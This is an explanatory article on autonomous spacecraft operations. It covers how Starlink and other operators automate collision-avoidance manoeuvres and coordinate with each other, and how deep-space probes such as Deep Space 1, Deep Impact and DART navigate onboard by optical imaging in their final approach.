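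That estimate is probably too high. Lewis and Skelton had to use public orbit data, and they started from the highest collision probability each conjunction could have. The FCC has argued that such totals may reflect the method more than the actual risk. Starlink's lack of collisions so far also counts weakly against the higher figure, since four years without one would take some luck at 40% a year but not at 10%.

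SpaceX reported 22 occasions in the half-year to May 2026 when a satellite failed to reduce the collision risk as intended, and it attributes all of them to problems with information from outside the company. Inconsistent radar tracking caused 12, and newly launched satellites that nobody had properly screened caused five. In three more, the military's website was down and the warning came too late. The other two involved satellites whose operators supplied poor predictions or none. These failures, though few, give some support to the experts who doubted the data in 2019.

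### Is such a low threshold worth it?

A low threshold helps mainly by catching dangers that poor tracking hides. When tracking is so poor that even a predicted direct hit has a calculated probability of only 1 in 40,000, the usual limit triggers no alarm, but Starlink's does, because that probability is about 80 times its limit.

COMSPOC, a company that tracks objects in orbit, modelled the effect on a larger scale. According to SpaceNews' *Improved thresholds and SSA accuracy can reduce most satellite collision risk*, it found that operators who dodge when the chance of a collision reaches 1 in 10,000 remove only 7% of their collision risk, while those who act at one in a million remove 75%. Tracking ten times as accurate would also remove about 75% while keeping the usual limit of 1 in 10,000. COMSPOC has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the logic is sound, because better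 tracking reveals more real dangers without adding as many false alarms.

At Starlink's limit, a satellite would have to make more than three million dodges, on average, to prevent one collision. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that satellites are "frequently dodging ghosts" and shortening their lives by burning fuel. SpaceX describes the burden of its manoeuvres as considerable, but does not publish their size. If they resemble the examples given earlier, which changed a satellite's speed by between 2.5 millimetres and nine centimetres per second, 46 a year add up to between 0.1 and 4 metres per second. Climbing from the launch orbit at 300 kilometres to 480 kilometres takes about 100 metres per second, so fuel is unlikely to be the largest burden for Starlink.

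Frequent movement also disturbs the network. Ali and colleagues modelled the links between satellites in Starlink's oldest group during 2024 and found that 38 links a day, or 1.6%, did not last until the next day. Satellites changing position caused 88% of these losses, but that figure includes routine moves. SpaceX may also route its traffic differently from the model.

One dodge can also lead to others. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024) describes a case in which avoiding one piece of debris led to 27 further manoeuvres within Starlink, because satellites came too close to their neighbours. Each extra manoeuvre makes the constellation's published paths go out of date sooner.

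The low threshold for maneuvering still looks reasonable for SpaceX, because software handles the maneuvers and a collision it failed to avoid would threaten the rest of its fleet. An operator with three satellites and one analyst would get the same protection per satellite, but the analyst would have to spend time on the extra maneuvers.

### Where people still decide

The European Space Agency (ESA) reported in *Automating collision avoidance* (2019) that a typical satellite in low orbit received hundreds of alerts a week, about two of which needed hours of work by an analyst. If the probability of a collision exceeded about 1 in 10,000, several teams prepared a burn, checked that it would not create a new danger and uploaded the commands. Each satellite made such a burn a little more than once a year. Stefan Frey, the head of the German tracking company Vyoma, gave SpaceNews an average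 of two a year for operators in low orbit generally, about a twentieth of Starlink's rate.

Much of collision avoidance is already automated elsewhere too. *Collision avoidance*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes software that does the screening and designs the best burn, and calls the decision whether to go ahead a key part of the process. Since 2020, ESA has been developing CREAM, a system that would help with this decision and could negotiate with other operators. ESA's *CREAM* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the system was still a prototype on the ground. It could already produce alerts and usable manoeuvre plans, and ESA was preparing to test it in orbit.

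The French company Look Up is trying to automate collision avoidance from the ground, with software that detects a danger and commands a satellite to move. Its ATLAS² project would connect its radars to ground stations run by another French company, Skynopy. According to *Look Up selects Skynopy to advance automated satellite collision avoidance* in Military & Aerospace Electronics, the companies will first use a radio simulator and then, if the design passes review, try the system on a working satellite.

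The four satellites of NASA's Starling mission carry avoidance software that uses uploaded conjunction messages, much as Starlink's does. Amazon Leo and China's Thousand Sails, two large constellations still being built, would be more useful comparisons because of their size. But few operators have to report their manoeuvres, and SpaceX says it cannot compare its rate with the rest of the industry's.

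## How can a dodge in a crowded orbit make things worse?

A dodge can make things worse in four ways. It can move the satellite into the path of another object, leave other operators with a wrong forecast of where the satellite will be, fail or be the wrong size, or coincide with a burn by the other satellite. An operator avoiding debris in a quiet orbit can ignore the last risk and check for most of the others in advance. In a crowded orbit, many nearby satellites have their own engines and software, so a safe plan may become unsafe within hours.

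### Clearing one object and meeting another

NASA warns that avoidance burns often create new close approaches or make existing ones more dangerous. In the earlier example, a satellite is due to pass 400 metres from a piece of debris, with standard deviations of 200 and 100 metres, and drops back 330 metres to be safe. Suppose a second fragment is due to pass 900 metres behind the satellite at about the same time, with about a 1 in 10 million chance of a collision. The dodge reduces that distance to 570 metres and raises the chance to about 1 in 23,000.

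NASA would accept this burn, because it brings the original risk down to the recommended target and leaves the new conjunction below the usual limit of 1 in 10,000. The overall chance of a collision also falls, from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 22,000. A Starlink satellite would have to look for a different burn, because the new conjunction's risk of 1 in 23,000 is more than 140 times its limit. A stricter limit leaves a satellite with fewer acceptable burns in a crowded orbit.

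The satellite also keeps drifting from its original path after the danger has passed. In the example, the burn of 2.5 millimetres per second moves it about 650 metres in a day and 4.5 kilometres in a week, unless a second burn stops the drift. NASA advises operators to have the new path screened against the whole catalogue. Some operators check it only against the conjunction messages they already hold for nearby objects. This check works for debris, which cannot manoeuvre, but it misses any burn that another operator has not yet announced.

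### Forecasts that no longer hold

Suppose another operator is still using the ephemeris from before the burn. A day later, it expects its own satellite to miss the first one by 650 metres. With the same uncertainties as before, it calculates a collision probability of about 1 in 80,000 and does nothing. If the burn shifted the first satellite 650 metres towards the second, the correct predicted miss distance is now zero and the collision probability is 1 in 400. The operator can't detect this from the covariance, which accounts for errors in tracking and drag but not for an unreported burn.

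The late-2025 encounter that SpaceX uses to promote Stargaze was of this kind, since the other operator had not announced its burn. SpaceX did not name the satellite, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account for the figures.

In its July 2026 filing, SpaceX complains that some operators of manoeuvring satellites upload no ephemerides (predicted paths) for long periods, while others share them too late for screening. Some files contain impossible paths, such as a suborbital trajectory for a satellite in a stable circular orbit. In others, the stated uncertainties are far too small, which may be worse because software can catch an impossible path more easily than a plausible one with false precision.

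Even a good ephemeris takes time to reach the people who need it. Military screening can take up to 16 hours, but a Starlink satellite usually burns within about five hours of settling on a plan, so it may finish the burn before the military has compared that plan with anyone else's. Because of the same delay, operators who plan their burns by hand must submit their plans 16 hours ahead if they want self-steering satellites to take them into account.

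### When the burn goes wrong

An error of a few per cent in a burn does little harm. If the thruster gives only half the planned push, the satellite in the example moves 165 metres instead of 330, and the chance of hitting the debris is about 1 in 22,000. That is below the usual limit but 14 times NASA's target. If the thruster doesn't fire at all, the chance stays at 1 in 3,000, no worse than if no dodge had been planned.

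A failed burn is most harmful when another operator has relied on it. If the other object is a working satellite, its operator may have cancelled a dodge after hearing that the first satellite would move, and may learn of the failure too late to plan another. NASA therefore asks operators to submit a new ephemeris quickly whenever a burn does not go as planned.

Such failures are not unusual. NASA lists a propulsion anomaly on one of the four small satellites in its Starling mission, and a software bug in the handling of GPS data. The onboard planner needs that data to know where its satellite is. SpaceX attributes some of the bad ephemerides it receives to unreliable thrusters and badly planned burns, and it wants operators with such problems to stop manoeuvring until they can do it safely.

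### When both satellites move

The danger of both satellites moving is easiest to see if they are placed on a line. Suppose A and B will pass 400 metres apart, with the same uncertainties as before, and each is due to shift by 330 metres. If one operator's data show B behind A when it is ahead, that operator's satellite will move towards the other.

| What the satellites do | Resulting miss (m) | Chance of collision |
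|---|---|---|
| Neither moves | 400 | 1 in 3,000 |
| One moves away, the other stays | 730 | 1 in 310,000 |
| Both move away | 1,060 | 1 in 500 million |
| One moves away, the other towards it | 400 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Both move towards each other | 260 | 1 in 930 |
| One moves towards the other, which stays | 70 | 1 in 425 |

These figures use the same ten-metre combined radius as the earlier example. If each satellite had an enclosing radius of 8.5 metres, every probability would be nearly three times as high.

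If one operator has the geometry reversed, the two burns cancel out and the risk is unchanged, though both operators have spent propellant and believe they have solved the problem. If both have it reversed, the satellites swap places and end up 260 metres apart, with a collision probability of 1.1 × 10⁻³, about three times the original risk. If each had planned a shift of 200 metres instead of 330, they would be on course for a direct hit.

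If both operators have the same correct data, their most efficient dodges take the satellites in opposite directions, which is wasteful but very safe. The danger comes from wrong data or from burns made for another purpose. Hejduk and colleagues describe a case in which one constellation plans a dodge while the other plans a routine burn to hold a satellite's position. The routine burn is unrelated to the close approach, so it is as likely to go the wrong way as the right one.

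Hejduk and colleagues compare the danger of two satellites dodging into each other to one of the worst sources of debris in orbit, the 2009 collision between the American satellite Iridium 33 and the Russian Cosmos 2251. The comparison is loose, because neither satellite dodged in 2009, and Cosmos 2251 had been dead for more than a decade and could not have moved.

### Four disputed close approaches

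The best-known dispute began in late August 2019, when ESA saw that its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus would pass close to Starlink-44, one of SpaceX's first 60 satellites. ESA says it contacted SpaceX, which replied that it did not plan to act. The collision risk then rose above ESA's limit, and ESA moved Aeolus on 2 September, about half an orbit before the closest approach.

SpaceX said that on 28 August the chance of a collision was only about 1 in 50,000 and both sides agreed that no burn was necessary. Later military data raised the estimate to about 1 in 590, but a bug in SpaceX's paging system kept the engineer on call from seeing the messages about the increase. This is broadly consistent with ESA's account. ESA's burn worked because Starlink-44 stayed on its path, but ESA had no guarantee that it would.

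In the OneWeb case of 2021, the automation itself was in dispute. OneWeb's satellites have to climb through Starlink's orbits to reach 1,200 kilometres, and in early April one of them was due to pass close to a Starlink satellite. Press reports, citing military alerts, put the probability of a collision at 1.3% and the predicted miss distance at less than 60 metres. OneWeb's head of government affairs, Chris McLaughlin, told the *Wall Street Journal* that SpaceX had switched off its automatic avoidance system and could do nothing to avoid a collision, so OneWeb moved its satellite.

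SpaceX told the US regulator that there had been no near miss, that the probability had never exceeded the threshold for a manoeuvre, and that the satellites would have missed each other anyway. It did not deny that the system had been off, but said OneWeb had asked it to switch the system off temporarily so that OneWeb could make its burn. The companies therefore agree that the system was off and disagree only about what that means. If a person is going to move one satellite, the other one's computer must not move it in the meantime, because OneWeb could not have planned a safe burn around a satellite that might change its plan ten minutes later. The disagreement about the probability is harder to settle, because operators working from different orbit data can get very different results.

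China complained to the United Nations in December 2021 that its crewed space station had been forced to avoid Starlink satellites twice that year, in July and October. China said the satellite in the October encounter was manoeuvring continuously, with an unknown strategy that made its future position hard to judge. The United States answered that neither encounter had met its criteria for an emergency warning and that it knew of no attempt by China to make contact. China's foreign ministry then said its officials had sent several emails and received no answer. The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* discusses the complaint and the American reply.

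Both governments could be right about the risk. The Americans could have used Starlink's plan to calculate a low probability of collision. The Chinese controllers didn't have that plan, so they had to allow for any burn the satellite might make, and they had good reason to move their station because a crew was on board.

In December 2025 the complaint came from SpaceX. Michael Nicolls, a vice-president at the company, said that one of nine satellites launched on a Chinese Kinetica-1 rocket had passed about 200 metres from Starlink-6079, at an altitude of 560 kilometres. He blamed a lack of coordination, but qualified this with "as far as we know" (quoted in *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says*).

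*Chinese operators respond after SpaceX flags satellite close approach* (Ma) reports the Chinese companies' replies. CAS Space, which launched the rocket, said that it always chooses launch times to avoid known objects. It added that if the encounter happened about 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket, the launch was over and coordination was up to the satellites' operators. Cao Meng of Emposat, which provided tracking and control for nearly all of those satellites, doubted the 200-metre figure because American trackers can only observe Chinese satellites from outside. His doubt is reasonable, but the Chinese side's ephemerides would have been the best way to settle it.

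### Agreeing on who moves

NASA's advice for automated constellations is mostly about making satellites predictable to their neighbours. Operators should announce each burn in time for screening and publish the resulting ephemeris, with a realistic covariance, where anyone can download it. The satellite should then carry out the burn as announced, even if a more efficient one becomes available, unless safety requires a change. Read strictly, this means making some burns that later tracking shows to be unnecessary. That wastes some propellant, but other operators will already have planned around the announced path.

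NASA gives two situations in which people on the ground might need to pause or abort a planned burn: a surprise conjunction that the burn would create, and an encounter with another working satellite that staff on both sides are handling together. Operators should also be able to suspend automatic avoidance temporarily so that another operator can move its satellite, as SpaceX did for OneWeb. The satellite with avoidance suspended will not dodge anything else until its operator switches the system back on.

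SpaceX and NASA avoid most of these problems by agreeing that SpaceX's satellites do all the dodging, while NASA announces its own burns at least 24 hours ahead and sticks to them. Hejduk and colleagues consider the arrangement effective, though it leaves all the avoidance work to SpaceX and restricts NASA's maneuvers. Much of the industry also seems to leave the dodging to SpaceX, without a formal agreement. SpaceX reports that in the six months to May 2026, Starlink satellites made more than 200,000 avoidance burns, while other satellites moved to avoid them fewer than 20 times, not counting moves made under special agreements.

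For satellites passing through its orbits on the way up or down, SpaceX uses what it calls *time-domain deconfliction*. The visiting satellite is responsible for avoiding a collision while the encounter is still far in the future, and the Starlink satellite takes over as the encounter gets closer. If the visitor fails to move, or moves too little, Starlink still has time to act, and the operators don't have to discuss every encounter. Both satellites can move, but in separate periods, so Starlink can account for the visitor's maneuver, but only if it learns of the maneuver before it has to decide. The filing does not give the exact time of the handover.

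None of this works between two constellations that both replan at short notice. If each decides its burns only a few hours ahead and screening takes eight hours, neither can know what the other is about to do. Hejduk and colleagues call this "simply not resolvable" with the present system. Even if the two agreed that one side would always move, the other side's routine burns could still spoil the dodge.

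### The Starling experiment

NASA had reason to look for a solution because Starling's launch was originally going to leave its four satellites in the middle of Starlink's main layer. NASA later negotiated a somewhat higher orbit, at the edge of Starlink's highest layer. Starling's satellites also plan their own burns, so the two fleets were well suited to a test. The Starling 1.5 experiment replaced the eight-hour screening cycle with a computer on the ground that compares each new ephemeris with all other participants' ephemerides. It was designed to return results in under a minute.

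An operator can submit a path to this service in three ways. It can ask the service to screen the path without committing to fly it. It can offer the path on condition that the screening finds no serious conjunction, in which case the service adopts it automatically. Or it can declare the path final whatever the screening finds, which is the only accurate option for a satellite that has no engine and so can't change course.

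The engineers at first wanted every operator that could manoeuvre to use the conditional method, so that the database would contain only safe paths. They dropped the idea because whoever submitted an update last would have to move. An operator that updated its data hourly would face more conflicts than one that updated daily, and could reduce its work by sharing less.

Newman and Hejduk (2024), in *Automating Maneuvers*, also rejected a central authority that would order one satellite or the other to move. They explain that even the least controversial rule, that a satellite passing through should give way to those already there, has exceptions that operators of large constellations have negotiated with each other. A central computer would have to keep track of every deal, and operators from rival countries would be unlikely to obey the same computer.

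Their solution resembles a shared noticeboard. Each serious conjunction starts with the status "none", meaning that neither operator has taken a position. Either can then mark it "claimed", which is a promise to submit a safe new path shortly, and the other should avoid changing course until the encounter is over. An operator can also mark it "refused", perhaps because its satellite is broken, because there is no time left to plan a burn, or because the risk is below its own limit. The other operator then knows to act. If one control centre loses power and sends no update, the other can see that the conjunction is unclaimed and move its own satellite.

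The board doesn't force any operator to claim a dodge, so one that needs only 12 hours to act can wait until one that needs 24 has to claim it. The designers rely instead on the board's record, which licensing agencies could inspect afterwards to see who had dodged and who had waited.

Newman and Hejduk reported that the test, planned for January 2024, had been delayed by about five months because one of the four satellites kept restarting its software. Staff were to watch the automation with kill switches at hand and handle any dangerous conjunction manually. The two teams lowered the alarm limit well below the usual one so that they could test the system on harmless encounters.

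According to NASA, Starling used the service to accept responsibility for a close approach to a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the avoidance burn by itself. A NASA page revised in March 2026 describes the event as a "conjunction simulation test", so the satellites were probably never in real danger. Neither account gives the screening times achieved or the number of conjunctions the software missed, although the experiment had targets for both. The test is good evidence that two companies' automated systems can hand over responsibility without a phone call, but much weaker evidence of how well they would work on a day when hundreds of conjunctions need attention and both operators want to move.

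SpaceX now shares its Stargaze tracking data through the screening service. More than a dozen operators tried it privately before it opened to others in August. The service is free, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026), but SmallSat News reports that operators have to submit their satellites' GPS positions and planned burns. Newman and Hejduk had imagined a single service for everyone, perhaps in a neutral country, but this one belongs to the world's largest satellite operator. Chinese companies in particular may not want to give SpaceX their plans. Cao argues that governments have to settle the rules for sharing data.

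### How much contact is enough?

Many satellites can communicate with the ground only when they pass over a station, so they could not use a one-minute service continuously. Kim, Al-Husseini and colleagues (2026) simulated the effect of this limit in *Semi-Decentralized Multi-Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Under Communication Constraints*. They ran 200 simulations of each of 52 encounters between two manoeuvrable satellites. During the last 24 hours before the closest approach, each satellite could decide at least every two hours whether to speed up, slow down or wait. The goal was a miss of between four and seven kilometres, wide enough to be safe but no wider than necessary.

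Kim and colleagues compared three ways for two satellites to share information. In the centralised version, the satellites shared what they knew at every decision. In the semi-decentralised version, they shared it only after both had passed over a ground station. In the decentralised version, they shared nothing after the first warning. The comparison also included simple rules, such as firing thrusters at a fixed time before the encounter, to represent current practice.

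| Method | Runs that ended 4 to 7 km apart |
|---|---|
| Centralised | 60% |
| Semi-decentralised | 61% |
| Decentralised | 28% |
| Simple rules | 17 to 25% |

The semi-decentralised satellites did as well as the centralised ones with 28.5% fewer information exchanges, about 19 per encounter instead of 27. In two encounters that Kim and colleagues examined closely, the exchanges just before and after a burn mattered most, and the satellites could skip many of the earlier ones. No run under any of the three planners ended with the satellites less than a kilometre apart. The main drawback of not communicating was that satellites moved too far, missing each other by an average of 7.9 kilometres instead of just under seven.

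The study supports sharing plans around the time of a burn, but that last result doesn't show that operators who share nothing are safe. Even the decentralised satellites followed plans that a single program had worked out in advance, each designed to suit the other. Two rival companies would not have that advantage. The burns were also large, at half a metre per second, or 200 times the burn in the earlier example. One burn of that size shifts a satellite by five kilometres in under an hour, which makes overshooting easy.

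### When a storm moves everyone at once

Between 10 and 12 May 2024 the Earth had its strongest geomagnetic storm in about 20 years. Such a storm heats the upper atmosphere, which expands and drags satellites lower. A satellite that sinks ten metres lower than expected orbits slightly faster and gets about 95 metres further ahead of its predicted position each time round, or 1.4 kilometres a day. Self-steering satellites detect that they are sinking and fire their thrusters to climb back.

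Parker and Linares (2024), in *Satellite Drag Analysis During the May 2024 Gannon Geomagnetic Storm*, found that forecasters had misjudged the storm's strength and duration even a day ahead. Nearly half of all active satellites, most of them Starlinks, then manoeuvred at about the same time. Drag from the storm caused errors in the predicted positions of both debris and satellites, and the burns added to the errors for satellites. They concluded that this made it very difficult to identify dangerous conjunctions during the storm and for some days afterwards.

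The satellites made these burns to offset drag, not to dodge anything, and each burn was sensible for the satellite that made it. Switching the automation off would not have helped for long, because a satellite that stops offsetting drag soon drifts out of its place and among its neighbours. Sharing plans faster would have corrected the prediction errors due to burns, but dead satellites and fragments have no plans to share, and their paths depend on drag that forecasters got wrong.

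A storm would also have caused problems for the database of safe paths that the Starling engineers first considered. Hejduk and colleagues expected that in such conditions routine updates would often fail the screening, even with no burn in them, and that whichever operator updated next would have to move. If a storm again raises the risk of a conjunction that an operator has already dealt with, the noticeboard the engineers built instead puts it back on the list.

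## How do distant probes correct their course without waiting for Earth?

A distant probe can correct its course by photographing its target, calculating from the pictures how far it will miss, and firing its thrusters to compensate. Engineers call this use of pictures *optical navigation*. Doing this onboard matters most in the last hours before a probe reaches a comet or asteroid, when the pictures are finally sharp enough to aim by but people on Earth no longer have time to use them.

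### What the ground normally does

For most of a deep-space flight, people on Earth navigate the probe. *Autonomous Navigation for Deep Space Missions* (Bhaskaran, 2012) describes the data they use. A radio signal sent to the probe and back gives its distance and, through the Doppler shift, its speed along the line of sight. Two widely separated antennas receiving its signal at the same time give its direction. Pictures from the probe's camera show where its target is. The navigators fit a path to these measurements, design an engine burn and transmit the commands.

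Planning a course correction on Earth takes hours, even when the signal takes only minutes. In 2005 NASA's Deep Impact mission released a small probe to hit a comet. *Deep Impact Comet Encounter* (Wissler, Rocca and Kubitschek) reports that navigators stopped taking in new tracking data 11 hours before the last correction burn preceding the release. The onboard software that later took over updated its estimate of the path every minute.

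Radio tracking also locates only the probe, not its target. DART (2022), NASA's test of deflecting an asteroid by hitting it, was aimed at a body about 150 metres across. Bellerose, Rush and colleagues (2023) report in *Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART)* that the predicted position of that asteroid and its larger companion was at first uncertain by about 25 kilometres. Navigators reduced this uncertainty using pictures from the approaching spacecraft.

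### From a picture to a burn

Far from any target, a probe can find its position by sighting asteroids. The stars are so distant that they hardly shift as the probe moves, but a nearby asteroid shifts noticeably against them. One sighting places the probe somewhere on a line through the asteroid, and sighting a second asteroid gives another line, which crosses the first at the probe's position. The error grows with the distance to the asteroid. If the asteroid is 100 million kilometres away, an error of 10 millionths of a radian in its measured direction puts the estimated position off by 1,000 kilometres.

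When a probe is close to its target, its computer can photograph the target itself. *Autonomous Navigation for the Deep Impact Mission Encounter with Comet Tempel 1* (Mastrodemos, Kubitschek and Synnott) describes how Deep Impact's software located the comet's solid nucleus in its images. The software subtracted the camera's background signal and ignored every pixel dimmer than 35% of the peak, mainly to exclude the dust around the nucleus. It then averaged the positions of the remaining pixels, giving brighter ones more weight, to find the nucleus's centre of brightness.

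The computer also predicted where that centre should appear from its current estimates of the path and the camera's direction. A difference between the two positions could mean that the estimated path was wrong, but it could also come from noise or a small error in the camera's direction. The software therefore used 80 pictures from the previous 20 minutes to find the position, velocity and drift in camera pointing that minimized the sum of the squared differences.

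The corrected path gives the distance *m* by which the probe will miss if it does nothing more. Over a few hours in deep space the path is almost straight, so the burn needed is roughly

$$\Delta v \approx \frac{m}{t}$$

where *t* is the time left. Correcting a two-kilometre miss takes about 0.37 metres per second with 90 minutes left, but 2.7 metres per second with 12.5 minutes left. An early burn is cheaper, but it relies on pictures in which the target is only a few pixels wide.

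Before ordering a burn, the software has to decide whether the correction is worth making. DART's software considered the projected miss, the uncertainty of that projection, the remaining propellant and the time to impact, according to Richman, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues in *DART Guidance & Control, System Performance, and Challenges*. If the uncertainty is larger than the miss, a burn may only be responding to error in the estimate.

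### Deep Space 1 and the asteroid that was too dim

NASA's Deep Space 1, launched in October 1998 to test new technologies, carried AutoNav, the first autonomous optical navigation system used in deep space. AutoNav photographed asteroids, calculated the probe's path, adjusted the thrust plan for its ion engine and carried out course corrections. People had chosen the destinations and designed the original route.

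The early results were poor. *Autonomous Optical Navigation (AutoNav)*, by Riedel, Bhaskaran and colleagues, reports that stray light leaked into the camera, which was also less sensitive than planned. At first, AutoNav's estimates were off by about 10,000 kilometres in position and seven metres per second in velocity, which was still accurate enough for cruising between planets. New software in February and June 1999 reduced the errors to about 250 kilometres and 0.2 metres per second.

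In July 1999 AutoNav steered the probe to a close pass of the asteroid Braille and was supposed to keep the camera pointed at it. But Braille was 5 to 10 times dimmer than expected, and the detector was 4 to 5 times less sensitive than designed, so the signal was 20 to 50 times weaker than planned. It never crossed the threshold that engineers had set for recognising a target. AutoNav did not lock on, and the mission lost its close-up pictures.

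In a rehearsal, the same software had tracked its target to within half a kilometre, but at Braille it had no measurements to work with because of a number people had chosen before they knew how bright the asteroid would look.

### Deep Impact's last two hours

Deep Impact used the same navigation software for a harder task. The mission had two spacecraft, an impactor of about 370 kilograms and a flyby craft that would watch it hit comet Tempel 1 at about ten kilometres per second. They separated 24 hours before the impact on 4 July 2005, and the impactor began navigating for itself when two hours remained.

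Deep Impact's engineers prepared for a comet brighter or dimmer than expected. *Impactor Spacecraft Encounter Sequence Design for the Deep Impact Mission* (Kubitschek, 2005) describes alternative sets of camera commands with exposures half or twice as long as normal. Thirty hours before impact, the team unanimously chose the normal set, though it could still switch until three hours before impact.

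People had also fixed the times of the three main burns, but the computer decided their size and direction. The distances and burns in the table are from Kubitschek. The pixel widths follow from the camera's field of view, and each shift is the burn's change in velocity multiplied by the time left.

| Time before impact | Distance to comet (km) | Width of one pixel at the comet (m) | Burn (m/s) | Shift by arrival (km) |
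|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 min | 60,000 | 600 | 1.27 | 6.9 |
| 35 min | 21,000 | 200 | 2.26 | 4.7 |
| 12.5 min | 7,700 | 75 | 2.29 | 1.7 |

The first burn seems to have made the aim worse. The flyby craft had released the impactor on a path about 2.2 kilometres off target, but the burn shifted that path by 6.9 kilometres. If that was an overshoot in the right direction, it left an error of 4.7 kilometres, exactly the amount the second burn corrected. With the first burn alone, the impactor would have missed the nucleus. Mastrodemos and colleagues had described one possible cause before the flight. As a nucleus rotates, its centre of brightness moves, and the software can register this as false sideways motion of the probe. The plan allowed for such errors by spreading the correction over three burns.

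For the last burn, the computer also chose where to hit. It drew a circle around each point on the nucleus, as large as the expected aiming error, and kept only points for which nearly all of the circle, typically 95%, lay on the nucleus. It then chose the remaining point with the most sunlit ground around it. If several were equally good, it chose one on the side that the flyby craft would see best. If no point qualified, it would aim for the centre of brightness.

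People on Earth could not have chosen the impact site in time. The comet was about 134 million kilometres away, so a signal took nearly seven and a half minutes each way. Sixteen minutes before impact, the impactor took the pictures used to choose the site. Even an instant reply from Earth would have arrived only about a minute before impact, long after the last burn. The impactor hit a sunlit area in view of the flyby craft, 3.7 seconds after taking its last picture.

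### DART's last four hours

DART (2022) had to hit Dimorphos, an asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos, which is about 760 metres across. According to Bellerose and colleagues, navigators on the ground had guided the spacecraft accurately enough by the final weeks that it could comfortably have hit Didymos without further help. The onboard system, SMART Nav, had to tell the two asteroids apart and steer towards Dimorphos.

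*Successful kinetic impact into an asteroid for planetary defence* (Daly, Ernst and colleagues, 2023) gives the timeline of the DART spacecraft's final approach to the asteroid Dimorphos. The SMART Nav software took control 4 hours and 5 minutes before impact. The camera could not yet distinguish Dimorphos, and until it could, the software was programmed to steer towards Didymos, the larger asteroid that Dimorphos orbits. SMART Nav detected Dimorphos 73 minutes before impact and began steering towards it 50 minutes before impact. It stopped steering two and a half minutes before impact so that vibration would not blur the last pictures.

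DART made no burns until SMART Nav had locked on to Dimorphos. *NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) SMART Nav*, by Chen, Jensenius and colleagues, reports that the same thing happened in about 14% of simulated approaches. The thrusters then fired for a total of 28 minutes and 48 seconds. The main burn changed the velocity by nearly 45 centimetres per second, which, that far from the target, moved the arrival point by a little over a kilometre, roughly the distance between the two asteroids.

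DART hit Dimorphos at just over six kilometres per second, 25 metres from the asteroid's centre. Most of that error arose because the software aimed at what the camera could see, which was only the sunlit part of the asteroid. Chen and colleagues found that the impact was only 1.73 metres from the centre of the sunlit part, so the steering was far more accurate than the 25-metre figure suggests.

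Such accuracy depended on knowing exactly where the camera was pointing. Richman and colleagues describe in-flight tests that showed the camera drifting out of line with the star tracker, which measured the spacecraft's orientation. Part of the drift repeated every 30 minutes, in step with a heater that warmed the structure and slightly bent it. Engineers changed the software to switch the heater on and off much more often, which kept the temperature steadier and stopped the repeating drift. Without that work, SMART Nav could have steered the spacecraft towards the wrong place.

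SMART Nav was given control mainly because the usual cycle of tracking, calculation and checking takes hours, and only 73 minutes separated the first detection from the impact. Signal delay was a smaller concern, since Dimorphos was about 11 million kilometres from Earth and a signal took less than 40 seconds. Foust, in *Applied planetary science*, reports that controllers could still send commands until the final minutes and had prepared for 21 contingencies, none of which occurred. This was close to approval by exception, although the controllers would have had little time to work out a better burn than the computer's.

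ESA's Hera probe, launched in October 2024 to survey the two asteroids that DART flew to, has to avoid hitting them. Optical navigation like DART's can help, but Hera needs to respond differently to a doubtful measurement. DART had one chance to hit its target and lost nothing by continuing, whereas Hera is meant to stay near the asteroids, so it can back away and try again later.

### When stopping loses the mission

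Some manoeuvres can be attempted only once, so the usual retreat into safe mode would lose the mission. *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, makes an exception for these critical events. *Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events*, a NASA report, defines them as sequences that must succeed for the mission to reach its goals, such as entering orbit. The NEAR spacecraft missed its first chance to orbit Eros after its computer aborted a burn.

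For an event such as entering orbit, engineers load a *critical sequence*, a set of commands that the spacecraft tries to complete even if something fails. When NASA's Cassini probe entered orbit around Saturn in 2004, Spaceflight Now quoted a member of the team as saying that its sequence was "self contained on the spacecraft". Controllers had sent their last command about four days earlier.

Cassini's engine had to fire for about 96 minutes, and a signal took about 84 minutes to reach Earth. If the engine had stopped as soon as it started, a command sent as soon as controllers found out would have arrived more than an hour after the burn was due to end. Controllers could only follow the braking through the Doppler shift of the radio signal. Cassini's computer could switch to a spare main engine and resume the burn. During the cruise, engineers had revised the onboard responses to high and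 low tank pressure because a leaking regulator had made the original ones unsuitable.

According to Wissler and colleagues, Deep Impact's flyby craft was on course to hit the comet when it released the impactor. Twelve minutes later the craft had to make a burn of 101 metres per second to slow down and pass 500 kilometres from the nucleus.

If a fault interrupted the sequence, the computer could repair the fault and resume from a marked point. For instance, if the two craft had already separated, it would go on to the burn instead of trying to separate them again. Each command also had a time limit. If the repair took too long, the computer skipped that command and waited for the next, so that an early delay would not make the later commands late.

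The engineers switched off more of the fault protection as the impact approached. Two hours before impact, they disabled safe mode because the craft would not have had time to recover from it. The craft could still replace major hardware that failed until seven minutes before impact, when the engineers disabled those responses too. That left only basic hardware protection and the ability to restart the processor.

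One alarm during the flight supports this approach. As the impactor separated, the flyby craft's software reported that it was pointing too far from its intended direction. The cause was a change in attitude-control timing that the simulator was not accurate enough to reveal. The engineers had not yet re-enabled the fault responses, so the sequence continued and the burn went almost exactly as planned. If the responses had been active, they could have interrupted the sequence on a healthy spacecraft just before it had to get out of the comet's way.

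The arrangement also had a weakness, because the project had removed a communication link between the craft's two computers to save money. If the main computer had failed and the backup had taken over, people on Earth would have had to reconfigure the craft and restart the sequence. Signals took 15 minutes to make the round trip, so the mission could have lost most of its pictures if this had happened in the last two hours.

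### Finding a position without steering

Other tests have focused on how a spacecraft finds its position. KinetX's *Milestone in Space Autonomy* reports that the company's navigation software ran on NASA's small LunaH-Map spacecraft, where it corrected the pictures, used the stars to work out where the camera was pointing, and measured the positions of planets. The company does not claim that the software steered the spacecraft.

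NASA's four Starling satellites have tested a related method in Earth orbit. Their system, FALCON, uses other satellites and debris as landmarks instead of asteroids. NASA reports that FALCON matched objects seen by the satellites' star-tracker cameras to an onboard catalogue of about 20,000, then used those objects to determine Starling's orbit without GPS.

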